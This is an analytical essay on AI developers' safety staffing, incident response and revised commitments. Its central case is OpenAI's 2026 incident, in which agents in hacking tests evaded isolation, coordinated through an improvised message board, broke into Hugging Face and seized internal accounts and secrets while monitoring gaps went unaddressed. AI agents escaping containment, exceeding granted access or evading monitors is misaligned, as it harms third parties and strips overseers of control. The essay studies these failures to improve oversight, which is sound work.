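In an invented example, a developer's monitors raise six alerts a day at random times, and each takes an average of two hours to investigate. A single responder on duty around the clock would be busy for an average of twelve hours a day. Even with the other twelve hours free, half of all alerts would arrive while the responder was dealing with an earlier one. The table uses the same assumptions as the queue model described earlier.

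| Responders on duty | Time each is idle | Alerts that wait over 30 minutes | Staff needed to cover the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 44% | 5 |
| 2 | 75% | 7% | 9 |
| 3 | 83% | 1% | 13 |

To start on 99% of alerts within half an hour, the company needs three people on duty, even though alerts take up only a sixth of their time. Their reserve margin is 500%, compared with 15% for the invented testing team. Between alerts, they can do other work, such as improving the monitors, as long as they can drop it immediately.

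Someone who reads a warning quickly also needs the authority to stop the work. Suppose stopping a test costs $50,000 in lost time and computing, and letting a dangerous one continue could cost $50 million. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above one in a thousand, so most justified stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. A person who expects blame for every false alarm will wait for much stronger evidence than the company should want.

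### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI described on August 26 in a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the AI agents in its hacking tests from each other and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions, cooperated, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own systems while looking for ways to solve their tasks. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

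The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
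| July 4–5 | An internal software service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and fixed the flaw it had found |
| July 7 | No new warning | Resumed the hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | No recorded alert while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
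| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | Responders found evidence linking the agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face, began containment and informed the public |

OpenAI could have stopped the agents in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the thezvi blog, argues in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the team decided not to halt the work or tell its superiors what it had seen. OpenAI says that the team observed the behaviour, but not whom the team told, if anyone. The team may have kept the information to itself, or it may have told someone who did not pass it on.

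The June warning is more puzzling. The on-call staff read the alert and found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a route through the network. Yet when that service failed eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the message board existed. The June 27 decision is also missing from the timeline in OpenAI's post and from the table of key events at the end of its technical report.

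Staff may have let the test continue for an innocent reason. A hacking test is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like an attack, so a responder who traced the alert to such a test could easily have thought the test explained it. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. Mowshowitz complains that the technical report contains no employee reasoning, which outsiders would need to judge this decision.

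In July, OpenAI treated the failure as a problem with one piece of software. It removed the access that agents had exploited, told the software's maker about the flaw, and restarted the tests two days after taking the service offline. The repair removed one route but not the agents' incentive to look for another. According to OpenAI's timestamps, agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8.

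OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

### How long did OpenAI take to respond?

The break-in happened almost entirely over a weekend. OpenAI's timestamps, converted to California time, show that agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems at 9:38 p.m. on Friday, July 10, and made the last large copies shortly before 6 p.m. on Sunday. The June 27 alert came on a Saturday, the software failure began on July 4, a Saturday and a public holiday, and the final alert came early on a Sunday morning. A response team that worked only on weekdays would have been off duty for all of these events.

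OpenAI had people on call, and they responded to the alerts in June and early July. More responders would probably not have helped during the break-in, because OpenAI records no alert for them to answer. The company already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal use of its coding agents, but not in the hacking tests. It had also deliberately switched off some of its usual safeguards for those tests.

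According to OpenAI, the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. It also assumes that whoever got the alert would have stopped the test, which the on-call staff did not do in June.

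A monitor raised the July 19 alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 16:48, they were still creating administrator accounts. OpenAI doesn't say exactly when it stopped the tests, but it says the agents' accounts were removed in the first hours of July 20, about twelve hours or more after the alert. Part of this delay is understandable, since an unusual account request could have many causes. But the agents did some of their most serious damage inside OpenAI after the alert.

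Finding every running copy of the models took even longer. OpenAI's teams reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on July 29 they found another version still running and stopped it. More responders might have found it sooner, but the main problem seems to have been that OpenAI had no complete list of what was running where.

In August, OpenAI went much further, announcing a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold after that, moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and delayed the release of Astra. OpenAI says the work has come at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Staff who move from research may need time to become useful at security, but OpenAI evidently had people it could reassign once its leaders decided that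 safety work came first.

OpenAI had also shown that it could act on warning signs from a single model. In a July post about models that work unattended for long periods, OpenAI described one that spent an hour finding a way around restrictions on outside access. The company paused internal access to the model after seeing failures like this.

### The employees who complained about monitoring

On September 29, The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) that two employees had warned top executives months before the break-in. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the article's opening paragraphs. The employees wrote in emails that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible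 so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

The newspaper had seen the messages, so this is stronger evidence than anonymous recollections alone. The employees identified the right weakness, though they didn't predict the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later confirmed that its reasoning monitors had not covered the tests in which the attack began.

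*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) is a fuller summary of the article, in Chinese. Independent researchers said they had found flaws that exposed OpenAI's source code, staff messages and ChatGPT users' conversations, and that the company at first did not take their reports seriously. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating its competitors than protecting its infrastructure.

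OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers report. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster. But a reporting channel is useful only if whoever receives the report can change the plan, and these employees had already reached top executives.

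Staff may also hesitate to raise concerns if they think they could be fired for it. In October, three former employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to fire them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whoever is right, a dispute like this could discourage other employees from reporting problems.

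### Staffing, launch dates or unclear responsibility?

There is little direct evidence that OpenAI had too few responders. The company has not published how many people were on call or how many other alerts they had to handle. An overloaded responder might have been quicker to accept a harmless explanation in June, and a larger team might have investigated more thoroughly before restarting the tests in July. But people did read and investigate the alerts, so a simple failure to respond can't explain what happened.

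The evidence for pressure from the release schedule is stronger. If the newspaper's account is right, executives gave the schedule as their reason for continuing the tests. That would be an allocation decision, and hiring more responders would not have changed it. It is less clear whether the schedule affected later decisions. The model that did most of the damage was never going on sale, although GPT-5.6 Sol was in the same tests and came out in July. OpenAI has not said why it restarted the hacking tests after two days, or whether a launch date influenced the on-call staff in June.

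The best evidence is for gaps in responsibility, because OpenAI admits them. It wrote that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that dealing with it could require several specialist teams. A central part of its planned remedy is to specify which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, so its staff probably did not already know. OpenAI also says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. A security team would naturally look for the flaw that let an intruder in, whereas an alignment team might have asked why the models were trying to get out and whether they would try again.

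These explanations are compatible. Leaders who want tests to finish on time have little reason to let a junior responder stop them, and a responder without clear authority will tend to let the tests run. But extra staff would have helped OpenAI only after it had extended its monitoring to the tests and decided who could stop the tests.

More evidence may still emerge. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that attorneys general in other states have asked it to preserve documents. The outside investigators could not settle the matter because OpenAI let them examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). That period leaves out the first warning and the final response.

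### xAI's round-the-clock team

xAI had promised a dedicated response team more than a year earlier. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Among other remedies, it promised a "24/7 monitoring team" to respond when Grok gave bad answers that automated systems had missed. The purpose was to react faster, but xAI didn't say how fast, how many people the team would have or when it would start.

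Less than eight weeks later, Grok published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and explained that a faulty update had been active for 16 hours. The posts were public and users were complaining about them, so a team on duty around the clock with the power to switch the bot off should have been able to stop them much sooner. xAI may not have set up the team yet, or the team may have lacked the authority to act, and it is unclear from the company's explanation which was the case.

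In January 2026, users were using Grok's image feature to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. X restricted image generation to paying users on January 9 and announced further limits on editing pictures of real people on January 14, about two weeks after the images began to attract wide attention. Overnight monitors could have noticed the images within hours, but restricting a popular feature is a decision for senior managers. The delay therefore seems to have had more to do with the company's priorities or lines of authority than with a lack of monitors.

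Grok's misbehaviour was visible to anyone who used X, while OpenAI's agents were acting inside a test environment that few people were watching. Sabin notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. According to 杨's summary, Google has disclosed such a case too, and in all three companies' cases the models acted without their developer's knowledge. More staff to respond to alerts would not have helped until someone or something raised an alert.

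### What can be measured now?

OpenAI has since made several promises about how it will respond to incidents, some of which include numbers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and can stop them. The system addresses a problem from late July, when OpenAI needed days to find every copy of a model.

| What OpenAI has promised or described | Time limit | Is it measurable? |
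|---|---|---|
| Notifying security and research staff after a monitor detects worrying activity | A goal of 30 minutes | Yes, from alert records |
| Pausing the activity in the most severe cases, unless staff can show that the alarm is false | 30 minutes after the alert reaches them | Yes, if "false" has a clear definition |
| Stopping a model's output through Control Room | 35 seconds after the decision | Yes, in a drill |
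| Monitoring the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests where they use tools | None needed | Yes, with a complete list of runs |
| Clarifying who must respond and who can stop or restart work | None | Only whether the rules exist |

The second promise is the most important change. In June, the tests continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop them. Under the new rule, staff should stop an activity unless they can establish that the alarm is false. The earlier example suggests this is the right default, since an unnecessary pause does far less harm than an escape.

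Staff could still make the same mistake under this rule. The June alert was accurate, and staff correctly traced it to a hacking test. If they labelled a similar alert false because hacking tests are supposed to look suspicious, the rule would not require a pause. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents. The list could close this gap if it is clear.

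The three time limits add up to about an hour from detection to shutdown. On July 19, that would have been fast enough to stop the agents before they read OpenAI's stored secrets. But each limit starts only after a monitor has noticed something or a person has made a decision, so none covers the time between the start of the misbehaviour and its detection, which was eight days for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could also miss two of the limits without clearly breaking a promise, because thirty minutes is a "goal" for notifications and responders are "expected" to pause severe cases.

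OpenAI has made other commitments that are harder to measure. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September with six reports, introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases of misalignment. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called its guidelines initial and expects them to change. The fired employees told NPR they worried that the company might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which OpenAI denies.

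None of these promises includes the number of responders. OpenAI says the most severe alerts will reach someone at any hour, but not how many people are on duty or how many alerts each already has to handle. In the invented example, a single responder also provided round-the-clock cover, but often responded too slowly to meet a 30-minute limit.

OpenAI may eventually need fewer people for the first response. It is building a system that would automatically end a test if the staff it alerts don't answer within a short time, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without any human decision. This would help when a responder is overloaded or asleep. People would still have to investigate each shutdown and decide when to restart, and on July 7 the decision to restart gave the agents another chance.

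## Should a company that cannot keep a promise rewrite it?

If a company has promised more safety work than it can do, it can find more staff and time, break the promise, or rewrite it. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since publishing it in September 2023. It has explained most of these revisions, which makes the policy an unusually well-documented case of a developer changing its promises.

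### Evaluations that ran three days late

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some evaluations three days late. The delay was trivial, but Anthropic also loosened the schedule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had required it to reassess a model comprehensively after at most three months of improvements, and version 2.0 extended this to six months. Anthropic explains in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. In its announcement at the time, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, it also describes the new version as based on experience with the old one.

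Cutting the assessments from four a year to two was a sensible response to overcommitment. If each one takes a team five weeks, the change frees ten weeks a year for building better tests. Hiring more evaluators might have done the same, but the changelog gives no staffing figures, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have kept the original schedule.

In the same revision, Anthropic removed a rare promise of a specific amount of capacity. It had planned to use 1% of compute for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the full extent of its abilities. It replaced this with a general requirement to match the effort a potential attacker would make, because specific methods go out of date. That is a good reason not to specify the tests years ahead, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also removed the amount of compute.

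### The next safety level

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter protections for more capable models. In 2023 the company promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know the next level's requirements before it needed them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article published in the newsletter Obsolete on the day of the release, pointed out that the company's policy at the time did not publicly define ASL-4.

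A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", because a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would make ASL-4 necessary. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is getting close to those abilities, and that the current policy didn't include them.

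On March 31, 2025, Anthropic recorded in its changelog that it would no longer promise to define evaluations for the next level in advance, which supports the substance of Obsolete's account. Anthropic thought the promise added needless complexity because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, but Obsolete found it only in a marked-up PDF, not in the main version history on the company's website.

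Anthropic dropped its promise of a definition less than two months before releasing Opus 4, the model that made the definition due. According to Obsolete, the definition was due even earlier, before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, and Opus 4, released in May, was very probably in training by March. In Anthropic's defence, even in May it had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, and it adopted them because it couldn't rule out the need.

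A second change that spring is harder to defend. On May 14, about a week before the release, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. According to the changelog, the dangers did not warrant such protection. Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on the policy at the time, later gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks stopping skilled employees with authorised access was unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Both reasons may be true, but people who read the changelog in 2025 would not have learned from it that time was short.

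### What version 3.0 dropped and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite published on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise.

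The promise had always been conditional. GovAI points out that in 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic put this exception in a footnote, and many people thought the pause was binding.

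Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the industry. It promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Its recommendations include Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting models against theft by states. Anthropic promises to meet this sort of standard for its most capable models only if it has a clear lead or if all its serious competitors are meeting it too.

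In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some biology studies take so long that stronger models are released before the results arrive. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the company feared that a single developer could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone. As an example, it quoted RAND's view that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible".

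Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect Anthropic's models from state-backed thieves within about two years, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar. The quotation doesn't show that Level 4 is impossible, because on his account Anthropic could have kept the promise by falling behind its competitors. Its refusal to do so may be wise, but it reflects the company's priorities as well as a shortage of time.

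Anthropic added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Risk Reports cover some unreleased models as well as public ones, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The Roadmap lists public goals that are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. The policy also provides for outsiders to review, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. These reviewers don't judge whether the resulting decisions were safe, and Anthropic doesn't promise to publish their findings, though it does promise to ask for public findings when outsiders review a Risk Report.

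The rewrite came 19 days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and it also removed the threshold that the company had struggled to show the model was below. Anthropic had already published the required written safety case for Opus 4.6, so the rewrite didn't let it avoid that duty. But GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer promises such a case for later models, though its Risk Reports may include some of the same information.

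Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and on December 2, 2026, its policy page still listed version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026). One revision clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks it should. Another let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold it accountable, demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4 reduced the workload by letting each report describe the company as it stood up to 30 days earlier. Anthropic said this would spare staff from having to add very recent changes at short notice.

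### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0. He is enthusiastic about the rewrite because he thinks promising specific safeguards years ahead can make a company less safe.

Such promises can take staff away from more valuable work, because the employees who care most about safety often do much of the work a policy creates. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, for example, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network, which make a huge model file harder to steal. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

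Rigid promises can also lead people to follow the letter of a rule but ignore its purpose, especially if they think the rule is unreasonable. Karnofsky presents this as a general risk and gives no detailed example from Anthropic.

Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, at great cost. Karnofsky's most worrying point is that he therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but his account is still evidence that a strict promise can bias the tests meant to trigger it.

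Karnofsky also argues that impossible goals motivate people poorly, just as he runs faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record. Anthropic made its models much harder to misuse for biological weapons because the goal was difficult but achievable, and because a public promise got many busy teams to cooperate. For ASL-4, the choice seemed to be between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements that might not be enough.

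The Roadmap provides some early support. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It reported success in October 2026, almost three months before its target date. But Anthropic already had a technical plan when it set the goal, and it judged the result itself.

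The evidence on declaring dangers is less encouraging. If harsh consequences were the main obstacle, removing them should have made it easier for Anthropic to declare that it had crossed a threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement may have an innocent explanation, since Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research that same month and admitted that it was hard to define.

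### The people who relied on the promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The employees had said this in answer to his complaint that Anthropic was making AI more capable after giving the impression that it wouldn't. Habryka therefore called the rewrite a "meaningful breaking of a promise", though he appreciated Karnofsky's openness and thought Karnofsky had always been clear and consistent.

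Habryka had also warned Anthropic employees that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that the company would eventually change the standard. By his account, they dismissed this and told him the company was on track. If he is right, Anthropic could have learned years earlier that it had promised too much if it had listened to critics.

People may act on a company's promise long before it falls due. Somebody may take a job there because the company has promised to pause, or decide that a law is less urgent. The company keeps the benefit of those decisions after it changes the promise, so even a justified revision can be unfair to the people who relied on the original. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself, but he thinks people should judge a revision mainly on whether the new policy is better.

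Critics also doubt that a company can bind itself with a promise it is free to revise. When Obsolete raised this in 2025, Anthropic replied that it could not simply change the policy at any time. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose a change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Trust. Karnofsky adds that he spent a year getting version 3.0 through this process. The process slows changes, but people who relied on the promise have no vote in it.

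### Slowing down without a promise

Nine months after dropping the implied promise to pause, Anthropic still postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protection against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

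Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work.

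These delays support Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a rigid promise. They also weaken the argument that a company sacrifices too much by slowing down when its competitors don't, at least for a period of weeks. Karnofsky feared that the old policy would require a pause of years, which would be a much greater sacrifice.

The critics object that nobody outside Anthropic could have counted on these delays. The company decided when to stop and will decide when its security is good enough to continue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants to slow it down.

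An overcommitted company could also develop its models more slowly. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing the growth of models' abilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Slower development gives safety teams less to do in any given month, so the company may be able to keep the promises it has already made.

### A minimum number of staff

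Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI at first had a rather negative view of version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could have kept the old promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They preferred the third option because a pause would have meant falling behind, and relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk.

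Williams and Freund were still seriously concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without copying the Risk Reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, and suggested that it commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its Roadmap.

This suggestion avoids most of Karnofsky's objections. A company can promise that 80 people will work on security next year without predicting which safeguards will work, and those people can change tasks when priorities change. The company owes the same number of people whether or not a model turns out to be dangerous, so the promise gives nobody a reason to hide a danger. The promise also doesn't depend on what competitors do.

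A staffing minimum does not guarantee good work, and a company could meet it by relabelling people who do something else. It would also need clearer terms than OpenAI's pledge of computing power, which did not make clear what the 20% referred to or when it was due. For example, a company could promise at least 80 full-time security staff in every quarter, not counting anyone who spends more than a day a week on products, and publish the actual number afterwards. Another useful condition, based on Anthropic's rule for its reassigned engineers, would be that staff stay until they have met a stated standard.

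### Other companies' promises to pause

Anthropic isn't the only company to have retreated. The Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds.

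Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied largely on what the companies had published and on a survey that only five completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry's approach to risk. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers can add their own safety controls.

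The grades don't reliably show which companies kept a promise to pause, since Anthropic ranked first after dropping its own and companies that never made such a promise had nothing to weaken. The finding about the four companies is more useful because anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of their policies. It fits GovAI's fear that others would lower their commitments too, but Axios does not report when each company made its changes, so Anthropic's rewrite may not have influenced the others.

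### When is a revision candid?

One test is whether the company changes the promise before it falls due, while people still have time to object. A later change may only excuse a failure. Anthropic's record is mixed by this test.

| What Anthropic changed | When | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every three months became every six | After some evaluations ran three days late | Frequent tests crowded out better ones |
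| It no longer had to define the next level's evaluations in advance | Less than two months before it adopted ASL-3 protections | Needless complexity |
| ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | About a week before those protections took effect | The danger did not warrant it |
| It dropped the implied promise to pause | Before it said it had reached the higher levels | One company could not do it alone |
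| Risk Reports could describe the company up to 30 days earlier | The month before the August report | Easier to be thorough |

The date of a change can mislead on its own, because a company that sees it is about to miss a deadline can rewrite the promise the week before. Anthropic changed its promise on testing frequency after missing a deadline, but it disclosed the delay and explained the burden the schedule had put on its teams. It changed its promise on insiders before the standard took effect, but did not mention the lack of time that Karnofsky later described.

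It also matters how long the company doubted the promise before telling anyone. Karnofsky first pushed for the rewrite in February 2025. Three months later, Anthropic published version 2.2 with the old promise still on its first page, and people outside the company could rely on it for another nine months. Anthropic had not yet decided to change the policy, and a company can't announce every internal argument. But Anthropic could have warned readers that it was reconsidering its most important promise.

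A company that cannot keep a promise should rewrite it, because otherwise it will either break the promise quietly or be tempted to pretend to have kept it. It should also disclose what it lacked, for example that the work needed 1,800 hours and the team had 1,200. If it could have found the missing hours by delaying a release, it should admit that it chose not to.

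## How could an outsider test whether the reserve exists?

When a company discloses that it had 1,200 hours to do 1,800 hours of work, outsiders can't tell whether either number is right. A company that claims to have enough resources may be counting staff who work on something else, or computing power that another team can take back. Regulators of nursing homes, oil shipping and banks have dealt with similar claims for years, and some of their methods would work on AI developers.

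Researchers have already proposed giving outsiders the access that such checks require. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors see how a developer allocates its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators cross-check what they learn from systems, staff and documents. GovAI suggests minimum staffing levels, which would give auditors a number to verify. The five tests in the table are a new combination of methods drawn from the three older industries rather than from these proposals, and no AI developer is known to have gone through them as a set.

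| Test | What the outsider asks for | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the promise measurable? | An amount of work, the unit it is in, what it is a share of, and a date | No amount, or one that two readers would calculate differently |
| Do work records match the claim? | Payroll, calendars and task logs for every week | Fewer available hours than the company claimed, or than the work needs |
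| Are the resources protected? | Contracts, budget rules and a log of refused requests | Another project can take the people or processors without the safety team's consent |
| Does an unannounced drill work? | Permission to trigger a realistic alert at any hour | A late response, or a responder who can't stop the activity |
| Does capacity hold at a peak? | A plan for two releases and one incident in the same five weeks | The launch dates stay and the tests shrink |

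### Can anyone calculate what the company owes?

US nursing homes measure staffing in hours of care per resident per day, so anyone can compare what a home provides with what its residents need. LTCCC, a group that campaigns for residents, did this with public data for the first quarter of 2026. The average home provided 3.75 hours of nursing per resident per day, 24.6% less than the expected 4.97. The expected figure is a benchmark rather than a legal minimum, but it corresponds to a testing team's workload.

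A plan can be very detailed and still leave this number out. Alyeska, the consortium that runs the oil terminal at Valdez in Alaska, had such a plan when the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef nearby in March 1989. The US transport secretary and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed it for the President in *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (Skinner and Reilly, 1989). They found that the plan ranked the habitats to protect and calculated how much floating barrier each one needed, but gave no clear guidance on how many people, how much equipment or how much time it would take to put the barriers in place.

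If the invented company with twelve evaluators promised "sufficient" testing staff, an outsider could not tell whether twelve was enough. If it instead promised 1,800 evaluator-hours before the launch of each frontier model, anyone who knew there would be eight releases could work out that they would take 14,400 hours. Outsiders could not have checked OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power this way, because OpenAI published neither the total nor a yearly schedule.

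The easiest way for a company to game a measurable promise is to choose a unit that makes its reserve look larger. The twelve evaluators provide 16,560 productive hours a year. If the company counted 40 paid hours in all 52 weeks, it would report 24,960 hours for the same people, and the reserve margin would rise from 15% to 73% without any extra testing. A company could also report a smaller load by calling a new model an update. The promise therefore has to define both a productive hour and a release, and the outsider should check that neither definition has changed since the last report.

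### Do work records match the claimed staffing?

Until April 2018, the US government rated nursing homes using staffing figures that the homes reported for the two weeks before an inspection. According to KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’*, homes sometimes guessed when an inspection was coming and could bring in extra staff. The ratings now use payroll records, which homes submit to CMS, the federal agency for Medicare and Medicaid. According to the agency's *Staffing Data Submission Payroll Based Journal (PBJ)*, every home reports the hours that each member of its care staff worked each day, within 45 days of the end of the quarter. The agency can audit the figures and publishes daily totals for each home.

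KFF Health News compared the old and new figures for more than 14,000 nursing homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12%. A trade group objected that the figures weren't comparable because the methods covered different periods and counted hours differently. Those differences may explain part of the gap, but some of it was probably exaggeration. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) quotes David Grabowski, a Harvard professor who studied the payroll data. He said the data clearly showed staffing rise around inspections and return to normal after the inspectors left.

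Daily records also exposed shortages that averages had hidden. In the last three months of 2017, a quarter of homes reported at least one day without a registered nurse at work. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that staffing was about 17% lower at weekends, and registered nurse staffing was 38% lower. Mukamel, Saliba and colleagues (2022), in *Daily Variation in Nursing Home Staffing and Its Association With Quality Measures*, counted the days when a home's staffing fell more than 20% below its yearly average. For nurse aides, the typical home had about 22 such days a year. Homes with high average staffing often had unstable staffing, so neither measure could replace the other. *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite* estimates that accounting for instability would change the staffing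 rating of 21% of homes.

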